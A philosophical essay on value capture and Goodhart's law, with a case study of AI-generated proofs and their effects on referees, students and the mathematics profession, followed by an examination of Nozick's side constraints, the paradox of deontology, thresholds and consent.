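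Nguyen does not think value capture is always wrong. He compares it to buying clothes off the rack, which saves trouble but gives a worse fit. Following Elijah Millgram, he thinks people learn what to value by trying out a goal and noticing how their lives go, so boredom and misery are signs that the goal doesn't suit them. When Nguyen took up climbing, he tried to move up the standard scale of difficulty, as most beginners do, and was miserable. Then he began looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them with control, and he came home happy. If the scale had captured him, he would probably have taken his misery as a sign that he needed to climb harder. A captured runner likewise treats the pain in her knees as an obstacle to reaching her total rather than as a reason to doubt the goal.

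For a while, professional rankings replaced Nguyen's own reasons for doing philosophy. In an interview reported in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he says he became a philosopher because he loved questions about the meaning of life. In graduate school he learned that philosophers rank journals and departments, and he became obsessed with moving up the rankings. He ended up writing philosophy that bored him, in a career he thought nobody would choose except out of love.

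### The law-school rankings

Nguyen's main evidence comes from *Engines of Anxiety*, a study of the *U.S. News & World Report* law-school rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the rankings began, law schools had different missions. Some concentrated on academic research, some on corporate law, and some on trying to serve poor communities nearby. Applicants read about the schools, visited them and talked to people, and choosing a school often made them think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be.

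The magazine's formula gives most weight to incoming students' grades and test scores and to how many graduates find jobs. It gives no credit for helping the neighbours. Espeland and Sauder report that a school with a distinctive mission like this fell in the rankings, and that donations and student interest then dropped sharply. Most schools gave up their original missions and changed their admissions and teaching to suit the formula.

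Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions among prospective students to see how they chose a school. They found that most now relied on the rankings. These applicants assumed that the aim was to get into the best school, and that the highest-ranked school was the best.

Nguyen thinks the schools' administrators may have valued their old missions as much as ever but been unable to keep pursuing them, which would be an ordinary case of bad incentives. Some applicants were also responding to incentives, since employers look at a school's rank. But most seemed to care about the rank itself, which Nguyen counts as value capture.

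Online discussions are imperfect evidence for this, because an applicant who cares only about job offers and one who has come to care about rank may both argue over whether a school should rank eleventh or fourteenth. Nguyen gives another example, from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, in which incentives explain less. The United Nations publishes an index that ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind it warned in a long report that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to climb the ranking, although no concrete reward depended on their position.

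### Goodhart's law

Value capture is easy to confuse with Goodhart's law, which began as the economist Charles Goodhart's observation about monetary policy. The popular version of the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, the running club's total is a fair guide to how much good the running does until the members aim to raise it and run farther than is best for them.

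This would happen even if the members disliked the total and ran only because somebody paid them by the kilometre. The measure would then be misleading and the incentives bad, but nobody's values would have changed. John and Shelley may instead have had a sound measure while their values changed. Their Fitbits probably counted accurately, and the walking may have done them good, but they had stopped giving enough weight to the opera and their friend, which a more accurate Fitbit would not have fixed.

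### The case for metrics

People often buy a Fitbit because they intend to exercise but never do, and a score to beat seems to get them walking. Nguyen accepts that this can make them more independent by helping them do what they had already decided to do. He also accepts that institutions need standardised measures. A grade leaves out most of what a teacher could write about a student's work, but it lets the student move to another university whose staff have never met the teacher.

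Some philosophers want scientists to design measures around the values of the people affected. Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, argues that this can ruin a measure. The Rossi-Forel scale, for example, sorted earthquakes into ten levels by signs that included "general panic" and "great disaster". People care about panic and disaster, but on this scale one earthquake had different intensities in different places, and nobody could say whether the gaps between levels were equal. Ohnesorge argues that seismologists were able to measure earthquake size on a quantitative scale only by keeping such concerns out of it.

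This is a good argument against tailoring measures to people's values, but Nguyen mostly wants people to tailor their values to their own lives. A scale that doesn't measure panic can serve seismologists very well, but a mayor who relied on it alone to decide which town needed help first would be misusing it.

*Is "Value Capture" a Convincing Objection to Gamification?*, an essay responding to a draft of Nguyen's paper, argues that he looks for reflection at the wrong time. Someone may have thought carefully about her values before buying a Fitbit and decided not to reconsider them every day, just as another person might decide once and for all what to have for breakfast. The essay argues that there is nothing wrong with this if she adopted the metric willingly and checks from time to time that her reasons still hold.

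Nguyen could agree, because a metric that someone regularly checks against her reasons does not dominate her reasoning, so it does not meet his third condition. The remaining disagreement is a factual one about how often people check. Nguyen says he has heard many people describe putting on a Fitbit for health or happiness and finding years later that they had forgotten the larger goal. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that a sensible decision at the start is not enough.

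The essay also argues that Nguyen should worry more about maximising. It claims that truly maximising a metric would make a person a kind of slave, even if the metric captured everything she valued. This fits the running club better than the holiday. John and Shelley could meet their daily step goals and then forget about them until morning, yet they still cancelled dinner. A target with a stopping point can displace other things if it comes first every day.

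Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, notes that the cover of Nguyen's *The Score* promises to explain how to stop playing somebody else's game, but that Nguyen admits near the end that he has no great answer. One person can take off a Fitbit, but it is harder for a profession to stop using a measure because its members judge one another by it, as mathematicians are now finding out.

### Solving as many problems as possible

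Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an August essay based on a lecture to that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, asks what mathematical research is for. His many answers include solving problems, building theories, understanding the world, training the next generation and making things of lasting beauty. These goals used to advance together. Solving a hard problem usually required inventing a technique, which other people then took up, taught to students and found uses for. So mathematicians could aim at solving problems, and the other goals would mostly be met as a result.

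Tao asks readers only to suppose that AI will soon be able to do a reasonable share of mathematical research at a reasonable cost, but by the end of 2026 this was hard to doubt. In November, Anthropic released an AI proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic then released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the 1970s, and that OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. By 4 December the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman was discussing how mathematicians should respond now that proofs are easy to produce.

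Tao begins with the open-ended, maximising goal of solving as many unsolved problems as possible. He then looks for ways people could pursue it successfully and still not get what they want.

The first problem, an old one, is that people who only want many solutions will produce many wrong ones. Mathematicians with public email addresses regularly receive supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. The second version of the goal therefore requires somebody to verify the solutions. Programs such as Lean can now do much of this work by checking every step of a proof once someone has written it in a formal language.

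But a proof can pass such a check without anyone understanding it. Tao mentions a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, where dozens of AI-generated proofs have appeared. Experts have yet to offer to vouch for many of them, and some of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to do so.

The same thing happened on a much larger scale in October, when OpenAI released 372 results at once. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Lean had checked some of them but almost no human yet understood any. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her, but found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Tao's third version rules out this kind of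 success by requiring that mathematicians can communicate and understand the results.

Clear writing is not enough either, and Tao thinks writing can be too clear. When people write up a proof, the parts they found hard usually show, perhaps in an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. AI can remove these signs and leave a text that is easy to read but hard to learn from. As a young man, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through papers like that. Other mathematicians have to digest a result in this way before they can use it in their own work. The fourth version therefore adds that the community must digest and accept the solutions.

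Even an accepted result may stay in a journal in its awkward original form. Over years or decades, mathematicians find a better proof, state the result more generally, connect it to neighbouring results and put it in textbooks. Many applications become possible only after that. So the fifth version, which Tao labels "final attempt?", also requires the solutions to become part of the definitive theory of the field.

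The phrase "as many as possible" appears in the first three versions but not in the last two. By the fourth version, the goal includes something that requires other people's time, so having more solutions is no longer obviously better.

### Why the goals came apart

A solution used to be good evidence of understanding, because people could rarely find one without understanding the problem. Braverman (2026) makes a similar point about importance in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*. Someone who proved a difficult theorem did not have to say much about why it mattered, but when machines can produce proofs in bulk, a theorem's importance has to be decided separately.

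Tao thinks that AI is especially likely to trigger Goodhart's law, partly because AI companies profit from achievements they can count and advertise. In September 2026 he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration against the companies' use of unsolved problems as a benchmark. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*). On the medallists' account, outsiders have adopted the profession's proxy but not the purpose behind it, unlike Merton's officials, who lost sight of the purpose of their own rules.

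Some mathematicians think the medallists have too fixed an idea of that purpose. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind (not the philosopher of games). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians came to accept proofs that rely on computers, as well as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb.

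This is a problem for Tao's suggestion that people should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. The classification as a whole might fail that test, but its parts had human authors who could answer questions about them, while at first nobody could do that for many of the October results.

### Referees and students

The participants here are mathematicians, and the flood of proofs harms some of them. Tao expects AI-generated papers to overwhelm referees, who check papers before publication, mostly without pay or credit.

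The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have tried to prevent this. Their reason, given in *Explaining the New Policies*, is that authors can now use AI to make progress on important open problems without understanding the problems or knowing why anyone studies them. For the 2027 conference, each author may submit at most five papers. Authors must give their names, and the organisers post every submission publicly, which should discourage rushed drafts. An author must also explain each paper in a 20- to 30-minute video. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it.

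The 2025 and 2026 conferences received about 800 submissions each. The organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more if they left the rules alone, and STOC's public list shows 1,665. That is about 17 papers for each of the 99 committee members, compared with about eight if there had been 800. The limit of five restricts how many papers each author can submit, but not how many authors can submit. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived under the old rules.

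More papers need not mean more work for each referee. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that submissions to a large AI conference roughly doubled in a year, to nearly 29,000, while its reviewing committee tripled to 28,000, so there were fewer papers per member. But the conference had to find almost 19,000 more people, and Verma notes that most reviewing falls to students and junior academics who are already overburdened.

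If the purpose of mathematics is understanding, exhausted volunteer referees who keep checking papers still serve it, just as the injured runners still raised money for the hospital. The referees' complaint would have to be that the profession asks too much of them, not that overworking them defeats its purpose. Tao's revised goal could make the overwork worse, because it gives more weight to the slow work of digesting results, which people have to do. He wants mathematicians to give refereeing and exposition more prestige, but that would not reduce the amount of work.

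The harm to students is different. As Tao says, producing correct homework does not train a mathematician. 정 (2026), in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, a Korean news report, quotes a doctoral student who worries that undergraduates have an almost irresistible source of answers beside them when they should be getting stuck on exercises and finding their own way out. A student who gives in knows no less than she did before, but she is harmed, like the boy in Johansson and Risberg's example, because she would otherwise have improved.

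So far the evidence for this is testimony rather than measurement, and some students surely learn more with AI than they would have without it. But if many stop learning, that defeats the purpose, because fewer people will be able to understand what AI proves.

A third group, people who do mathematics as a kind of striving play, for the sake of the struggle, may lose something too. They can still work on a problem that AI has solved, much as people still climb mountains with a road to the top, but that may be little comfort to someone who spent twenty years hoping to solve it first.

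### Whether a better goal is enough

Tao's fifth version is much better than his first. Under it, an unreadable proof is not a success, even if many machines have checked it. But universities have to decide whom to hire this year and can't wait decades to see whose results enter the textbooks, so they will judge candidates by something quicker to assess, and people will aim at that.

Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes the saying "Deans can't read but they can count," and adds that his fellow computer scientists too often count papers too. If they stopped, they might count citations or invited talks, which people can also pursue for their own sake. Fortnow expects trouble even with honest-looking measures such as statements about the use of AI. Once committees judge candidates by these statements, candidates will write them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. STOC's new video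 rule has a similar weakness, because it gives authors a reason to rehearse a script they don't understand, and a good talk is evidence of understanding only while few authors do that.

Other measures are harder to cheat and so protect the purpose better, but they tend to take more work to apply. Fortnow reports a proposal from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees should consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones. The candidate would choose the three, and the committee would test how well she understands them, perhaps by having her explain them at a blackboard. The limit removes much of the reason to write a fourth paper, and a questioner in the room can ask things the candidate hasn't prepared for. But testing candidates this way takes a good deal of the committee's time, so it would be hard to do for 1,665 conference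 papers.

Revising a goal also guards only against failures that somebody has thought of. None of Tao's five versions mentions referees or says that students must learn anything. Mathematicians could achieve even the last version for a generation or so with worn-out referees and hardly any new students. Training the next generation is on Tao's longer list, so the revised goal is still a proxy for part of what he wants.

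But Tao offers the fifth version only as a case study, and his method may be more useful than the result. He states a goal, imagines people pursuing it as hard as they can, works out what they would lose, and changes the goal. The sensible Fitbit wearer does much the same when she stops to ask how she feels. Mathematicians could repeat Tao's method whenever referees or students complain.

But they would need some agreement about the purpose, and Braverman describes a profession that has little. Some mathematicians think the point has always been human understanding, while others treat the field more like a competitive sport, or care most about joy, education or applications. An engineer who needs a reliable algorithm may be content with a proof that no one can explain.

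*Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026), a doctoral student's open appeal, asks institutions to decide quickly which kinds of work they want to encourage, and then to reward them. The organisers of FOCS, the other main conference in theoretical computer science, have started by asking their members. *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026) lists the conference's traditional goals, including selecting the best papers and introducing young researchers to the field, and asks which should remain priorities in 2027. If members keep both of these goals, a conference full of brilliant papers that no student can follow will have partly failed.

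## Side constraints: limits on what may be done to people

Rewriting a goal does not help someone whose injury really serves it. The mathematicians could mention referees in a sixth version of their goal, and the captain of the sponsored running club already counts every broken foot, but the best overall result might still involve wearing somebody out. An injured member would then need an objection that holds however well the goal is stated. The best-known attempt to supply one is in the third chapter of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which defends a state that does little more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud.

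### Rights as goals and rights as limits

Utilitarians judge acts by how much happiness they produce, and critics often complain that this leaves out people's rights. Utilitarians could respond by making it their goal to minimise violations of rights, with serious ones counting for more. Nozick calls this a "utilitarianism of rights" and thinks rights don't belong in the goal. Suppose a crime has enraged a mob, which is killing people and burning houses in part of a town. Someone could calm the mob by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. That would violate one man's rights but protect many other people's, so a utilitarian of rights has to approve.

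Nozick instead treats rights as side constraints. If someone has a goal G and the constraints are C, he should rule out every act that violates C, then choose whichever of the remaining acts does most for G. (Nozick doesn't claim that there is any G that people are obliged to pursue.)

An invented case shows how the three approaches differ. The sponsored club is about to run a relay for the children's hospital. Five members have stress fractures, and the deputy captain plans to tell them their scans are clear so that they will run. The club's fastest runner has a stress fracture too. If the deputy knew she was running, he would think the team strong enough and would not lie to the other five. The captain cannot warn anyone or stop the deputy, but he could tell the fastest runner her scan is clear so that she will run.

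| What the captain does | Lies told | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Lies to nobody | 5, all by the deputy | £5,000 |
| Lies to the fastest runner and tells the deputy she is running | 1, by the captain | £3,000 |
| Lies to the fastest runner and keeps it from the deputy | 6, one of them by the captain | £8,000 |

A captain who cares only about the money lies to her and keeps quiet about it, so that all six run. A utilitarian of rights lies to her and tells the deputy, because one lie is fewer than five. A captain who accepts a side constraint against such lies doesn't lie, even though the deputy will then lie to five people and the hospital will get £3,000 less than it might have. Nozick was thinking mainly of physical aggression, but a constraint against lying has the same structure.

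### Separate lives

People often accept pain for the sake of a greater benefit to themselves, as when they go to the dentist to avoid worse pain later. Nozick asks why a society should not likewise make some people suffer to bring larger benefits to others. His answer is that the dentist's patient also gets the benefit, but a society is made up only of individual people, with no larger being that both suffers and benefits. If a runner loses her leg so that others can gain a hospital ward, nothing she receives makes up for her loss. Nozick thinks that anyone who imposes this on her fails to respect the fact that she is a separate person with only one life.

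John Rawls had made a similar complaint about utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* objects that Rawls and Nozick both dismiss utilitarianism too easily. A utilitarian can say that it is always reasonable to reduce the total harm, whoever suffers it, and that going to the dentist is just the case in which one person suffers all of it. An essay in *Reading Nozick* (1981) adds that this reasoning requires only the common belief that it is better for ten people to receive a benefit than for one, not a belief in a social being.

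So Nozick needs the stronger claim that costs and benefits balance only within a single life. Taken strictly, this is hard to accept, because if harms to different people never add up, five deaths are no worse than one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, there would then be no reason not to turn a runaway trolley away from one worker and towards five. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) also charges Nozick with sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, and the charge seems fair. The separateness of persons may limit what the club can do to a runner, but that need not make the children's gains irrelevant.

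Even the strict claim is not enough to establish Nozick's side constraints. If the children's gains cannot outweigh the runner's loss, she has no duty to sacrifice herself for the sake of the total, but it does not follow that the captain would wrong her by imposing the sacrifice. To show that he would, Nozick also needs a claim about how people may treat one another.

### Using people

Nozick appeals to Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means, and explains it by considering how we may use a tool. The owner of a hammer has reasons not to leave it out in the rain, but only so that it will work next time. There is no limit on what she may do with it unless she uses it on other people. A club that rests its injured runners only so that they can raise more money next month is treating them the way she treats her hammer.

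Nozick thinks customers and shopkeepers may use each other as long as each gains enough to be willing to go through with the exchange. But someone who would refuse to take part if she knew the other person's plans is being used as a means, even if she is content at the time. So the captain uses the fastest runner as a means if he lies about her scan, even if she enjoys the relay. Nozick's principle forbids sacrificing people without their consent, so a runner who knows the risk is free to accept it.

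Kant did not draw Nozick's political conclusions from the principle. Neumann (1982), in *Side Constraint Morality*, cites a passage in which Kant allows governments to make the wealthy support people who cannot meet their own basic needs.

A rule against using people helps to explain why many people judge two well-known cases differently. Nearly everyone condemns a surgeon who kills a healthy patient for his organs. But Kamm (2024) recalls Philippa Foot's observation that even many nonconsequentialists would let the driver of a runaway trolley turn it away from five people and towards one. The surgeon needs the patient's body, whereas the driver would save the five just as well if the other track were empty.

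This rule protects participants better than outsiders. The hospital's money depends on the runners' bodies and labour, but it would get just as much if the pedestrian whom a runner knocks over had stayed at home. The pedestrian surely has a complaint too, so people who rely on this rule also need other rules.

Nye (2013), in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, thinks well of Warren Quinn's suggestion that involving someone in a plan is particularly hard to justify when the involvement in fact harms her. Nye observes that the harm itself is almost never the means in such cases. If someone pushes a man off a bridge to stop a trolley, the man's body stops it, and his death contributes nothing. By Quinn's standard, a captain can't defend himself by saying that he doesn't use anyone's injury because the sponsor pays for kilometres and not for fractures, since running the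 relay is what damages the runner's foot.

### The paradox of deontology

Because the captain respected the constraint, there were five lies instead of one. *Paradox of Deontology* (Hurley, 2013) describes the general problem. By violating one person's rights, someone could prevent two other people from similarly violating the rights of two more. Intuitively, she still must not do it. But if violations are so bad, it is strange that she may not commit one to prevent two, or five.

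Samuel Scheffler pressed this problem in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). His version does not assume that only welfare matters. Suppose a lie would prevent five others exactly like it and have no other relevant effects. Whatever is objectionable about the one lie is objectionable about each of the five, so the rule against lying seems to forbid the act that would best address the concern behind the rule. Scheffler concluded that philosophers could defend permissions to do less than the most good, but not constraints against doing the most good. Foot replied in 1985 by questioning whether it makes sense to call whole states of affairs morally better or worse, and Scheffler answered that the paradox remained.

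Many deontologists respond that duties are personal. A mother has a duty to look after her own children, and she may not neglect them even if doing so would shame two other parents into looking after theirs. Likewise, the captain has a duty not to lie, rather than a duty to minimise the number of lies told, and the deputy is responsible for his own lies.

This can look like an excessive concern with avoiding wrongdoing oneself. Nye imagines a utilitarian called Alastair sneaking up on a fat man to push him in front of a trolley and save five people. If an onlooker's only duty is not to push the man himself, he is allowed to keep quiet and let Alastair do it, which shows little respect for the fat man.

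Derek Parfit argues that personal duties can also be self-defeating, and Chappell's *Moral Goals vs. Side-Constraints* (2005) applies his argument to rights. Suppose two captains are each on course to break three promises, and each can either keep one more of her own or help the other keep two. If both attend to their own promises, each breaks two. If both help each other, each breaks only one. So two people who each aim to break as few of their own promises as possible can both end up breaking more than if they had helped each other. Chappell anticipates the reply that a constraint is not an aim at all, not even the aim of minimising one's own violations, which resolves the captains' case but not Alastair's.

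Another response focuses on the victim. Nozick writes that side constraints express people's inviolability, and Kamm developed the idea in *Morality, Mortality* (1996). How inviolable people are depends on what others may do to them, not on what happens to them. If the captain were permitted to lie to one runner to spare five, it would be permissible to lie to any member when doing so spared more people. If the captain is not permitted to lie, the deputy lies to five members, but he wrongs each of them, and all the members keep their inviolable status. This response also deals better with Alastair, since the fat man's status gives an onlooker a reason to shout a warning.

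It is less clear why a runner should care more about her status than about what happens to her. If the six injured members did not know which of them was the fastest, each would have a five-in-six chance of being lied to if the captain respected the constraint, but only a one-in-six chance if he broke it.

*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* (2026), an enthusiastic essay, describes Kacper Kowalczyk's argument against constraints, which relies on this sort of ignorance. Three people are shut in suitcases, one on a footbridge and two on the railway line below, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge would stop the train. It would cut each person's chance of dying from two in three to one in three, so all three have reason to hope that somebody pushes it. A deontologist who agrees to push has to explain why she would refuse if she opened the suitcases,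 no matter who was in which. If she won't push, she rejects an act that would improve everyone's prospects.

She could reply that hoping for something is different from agreeing to it, and that whoever is on the bridge still hasn't agreed to anything. That reply is consistent, but it would be hard to explain to the three people in the suitcases.

Mack's *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005) defends constraints from a premise that Scheffler accepts, that people have a prerogative to give their own lives more weight than an impartial sum would. If a runner may go home to rest her ankle even though the hospital needs the money, but the captain may lock the gate to keep her there, her permission is worth very little. Mack argues that the reasons for the prerogative are satisfied only if there is also a constraint against suppressing it. This is persuasive about the captain, but less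 so about the paradox, because someone who cares about runners' freedom to go home might lock in one runner to stop the deputy from locking in five.

Henning (2025) instead defends the restriction on killing one person to save another by appeal to "normative inertia", roughly the idea that changing course is harder to justify than staying on track. Earlier philosophers had proposed this, but Henning thinks they did not convincingly explain why there should be any inertia. Extending the idea from killing to running clubs would require care, since a club's current course may be what is hurting people.

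### What onlookers should hope for

Chappell (2022), in *Preference and Prevention*, asks what onlookers should want someone in the captain's position to do. Under what he calls *robust* deontology, onlookers should generally prefer that people respect constraints. Under *quiet* deontology, a constraint concerns only the person it binds, and onlookers may hope for the best outcome. Chappell thinks the robust view is more attractive but leads to a contradiction.

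His argument compares four outcomes of a case in which five murderers are about to kill five people. In *Five Killings*, a sixth person, the agent, does nothing and the five die. In *One Killing to Prevent Five*, the agent murders somebody else, which saves the five. In *Failed Prevention*, the agent murders somebody else to save the five, but they die anyway. In *Six Killings*, there are six murders, none of them committed to save anyone. He summarises the steps of the argument in *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, and they are roughly as follows.

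1. If constraints are robust, an onlooker may prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five.
2. She should much prefer One Killing to Prevent Five to Failed Prevention, since the agent's victim is dead in both and the other five survive only in the first. "Much" means by more than she would prefer one murder fewer.
3. Failed Prevention is no worse than Six Killings.
4. So she may much prefer Five Killings to Six Killings.
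5. But Five Killings has exactly one murder fewer than Six Killings, so she may not much prefer it.

The clash is easier to see with numbers. If each ordinary murder counts as a loss of 1, Five Killings scores −5 and Six Killings scores −6. The first step implies that One Killing to Prevent Five scores at most −5. The second implies that Failed Prevention scores less than −6, but the third implies that it scores at least −6.

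A robust deontologist might answer that she opposes the killing only while the agent can still refrain, and that after he has done it she can hope it works. But then she has no single ranking of the four outcomes, and she has to explain why her preferences should change once he has acted.

Most deontologists who have responded to Chappell have chosen the quiet view instead. In *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote* he names only two exceptions, Jake Zuehl and Andrew Moon. He says that one journal rejected the paper as uninteresting on the grounds that all contemporary deontologists obviously held the quiet view.

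Chappell then argues that quiet deontologists should stop interfering with other people. Suppose a robot will push a man off a footbridge to save five people if the onlookers approve it by majority vote. Quiet deontologists want the five to live, so they have no reason to vote against the push. They should abstain and let the one utilitarian among them decide. By the same reasoning, a member who overhears the captain planning his single lie should say nothing and hope the lie works.

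A reader objected that quiet deontologists can still sensibly argue for constraints in public because, outside philosophers' examples, violating them rarely makes things better. Chappell broadly agreed but doubted that most deontologists had thought carefully about where this applies.

On the quiet view, the captain still must not lie to the fastest runner, and that is the protection she needs most. But the view fits badly with the idea that people are inviolable. If he must not lie to her because of what she is owed as a person, it is hard to see why her teammates should hope that he does.

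### Whether constraints give way to catastrophe

In a footnote, Nozick says he hopes largely to avoid the question of whether people may violate side constraints to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". The usual example is a hidden nuclear device that will kill a million people unless somebody tortures an innocent person. Absolutists hold that the torture would still be wrong. Kant endorsed the saying that justice should be done even if the world perishes.

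Other deontologists believe in *thresholds*. They hold that a constraint applies despite bad consequences until they become dire enough, after which it may give way. In the simplest version, every constraint has the same threshold. On a sliding scale, a worse wrong has a higher threshold, so it would take much more to justify torture than to justify a lie.

Critics object that any particular threshold is arbitrary. If torturing an innocent person is permissible to save 1,000 people, why not to save 900? The line may be vague, like the line between warm and hot, with some cases still clearly on one side of it. More strangely, a sharp threshold would let someone make a killing permissible by putting another person in danger. Suppose killing an innocent person is permissible to save 1,000 people but not to save 999, and 999 are in danger. Someone could lead one more person into danger, then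 kill the innocent person to save all 1,000.

Another worry about thresholds is that they turn deontology into consequentialism with extra weight on one's own wrongdoing. Cook argues that the threshold view, also called moderate deontology, is still deontological because it puts constraints first.

Nozick's own example of a tool makes thresholds a problem for him. He imagines that someone lends out a tool on the condition that nobody uses it in a certain way unless the gain exceeds a specified amount, and he says it is still a tool, even with regard to that condition. By the same reasoning, a runner whom the club may cripple once the hospital gains enough is still a tool, even if the required gain is large. Nozick would therefore have to weaken what he says about inviolability if he accepted a threshold, or accept the nuclear explosion if he rejected one.

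Goals with no stopping point also create a difficulty for thresholds. With enough users, the benefits of the research team's discovery could pass any fixed threshold, just as they could outweigh any injury. A believer in thresholds can reply that only averting a catastrophe counts, and that many small improvements do not add up to one. By that standard, a hospital could never reach the threshold by seeking a better scanner, but it might during an epidemic.

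### Constraints and defeated purposes

A side constraint rules out one way of reaching a goal without making the goal less valuable. If the captain may not lie to get people to run, the hospital still needs the money, and he has good reason to organise a sponsored swim instead. By contrast, when a goal's purpose is defeated, there is no longer a reason to pursue the goal. Once the members of the original club are as fit as running can make them, adding more kilometres would be useless even if the captain found a painless way to do it.

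The two objections therefore give different answers about different versions of the club.

| Version of the club | Argument from purpose | Side constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Members run for their own health, and further running harms them all on balance | The goal no longer justifies running further | No objection if they run freely and know the risk |
| Members run for their own health, and one is crippled while the total rises and the others get fitter | Applies if the purpose is each member's health, but not if it is their health taken together | The club may not force or deceive her into running, however much the others gain |
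| The running injures members but raises money for strangers | No objection while the money still helps the strangers | The club may not force or deceive members into running, however much the strangers gain |

In the first version, a constraint would apply if the captain forced members to run for the sake of their own health. But Nozick concedes that his argument from separate lives forbids only sacrificing one person to benefit another. To rule out forcing people to do things for their own good, he needs a further argument about each person having her own life to lead.

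Compensation complicates the second version. In his next chapter, Nozick allows some violations of rights if the violator compensates the victim in full. That might let the club pay for a sprained ankle, but no payment makes up for losing the use of a leg. Nozick also writes that a system of violating rights and paying afterwards involves using people as means.

Nye's own theory makes constraints a little more like defeated purposes. He argues that benefits to some people are weaker reasons, or no reason at all, when they come at other people's expense. If so, the hospital's gain gives the captain little or no reason to lie. But the same money would count in full if it came from the swim, so the goal has not lost its worth.

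Consequentialists hold that the harms in the second and third versions can be justified. The sick children are separate people too, and each has only one life. In the earlier figures for the sponsored club, the patients gained six times as much as the runner lost. A consequentialist can ask why the runner's loss should be decisive when the children would lose far more if she stopped. The second version is harder to defend, because losing the use of a leg is much worse than being slightly unfit. But a consequentialist would accept that harm too if the others gained enough.

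This is less brutal in practice than it sounds. Course notes from Pomona College discuss a sheriff who could execute one innocent person to prevent a riot that would kill ten. A utilitarian can deny that the execution would do the most good, while accepting that the sheriff should go ahead if it would. In the club, members who discovered that the captain had lied about a scan would probably leave, and the sponsor might too. Chappell therefore thinks people should be disposed to respect rights and distrust their own calculations, though he denies that constraints have any deeper authority. A captain who followed this advice would hardly ever lie about a scan.

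Consequentialists can also ask what rights are for. In *Rights, Goals and Fairness* (1978), T. M. Scanlon, who had often appealed to rights against utilitarians, asks how anyone could justify rights except by the human interests they protect. If rights exist to protect those interests, it seems reasonable to judge them by how well they do so, much as we judge the Friday total by how well it serves its purpose.

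But consequentialists have trouble explaining why the injured runner in particular has a complaint. If the captain lies to her about her scan and she is crippled while the hospital buys its machine, they can say that he owes her sympathy and perhaps some help with her bills, but she would probably say that he also owed her the truth.

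## Harm to people who agree to it

Suppose the captain had told the fastest runner the truth about her scan, and she had run the relay anyway because she wanted the hospital to have its machine. She might be injured just as badly, but she could not complain that he had deceived her. Most participants have chosen to take part, unlike the pedestrian whom a runner knocks over. Nozick's constraints forbid sacrificing people only when they have not agreed to it.

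### What consent changes

Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, treat consent as a power to change what other people may do. A man who walks into a woman's house uninvited wrongs her, because she has a right that he stay out, but she waives that right if she asks him to dinner. They report broad agreement in medical ethics that a valid waiver requires the person to be competent to decide, understand the relevant facts, choose voluntarily and communicate the choice.

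If the captain lies about the scan, the runner thinks her foot is sound and has not agreed to run on a broken one, so her signature on the entry form does not excuse him.

Freedom from pressure is harder to define. If a captain threatens to expel anyone who sits out the relay, the members' agreement counts for little, because by refusing they would lose something they already have. A sponsor who offers each runner £500 only adds to their options, but a runner who is behind with her rent may still read the page about risks less carefully than she should.

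People also need to be able to withdraw, because they learn things after they have agreed. A runner who signs up in January does not know how her foot will feel at the eighth kilometre in May. If the captain holds her to her word, he is relying on a choice she made when she knew less.

Consent to harm does not make a goal serve its purpose any better, however. If every member of the original club freely signed a form accepting the risk of stress fractures, the captain would wrong nobody by organising the runs, but the members would have no better reason to run than before.

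### Volunteers in medical research

Medical research has ethical rules to protect people who agree to take part. The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, first adopted its Declaration of Helsinki on research ethics in 1964. The 2024 version says that the primary purpose of research on people is to generate knowledge, ultimately for the sake of health, but that this purpose "can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual research participants". It also requires that participants be free to withdraw at any time without reprisal.

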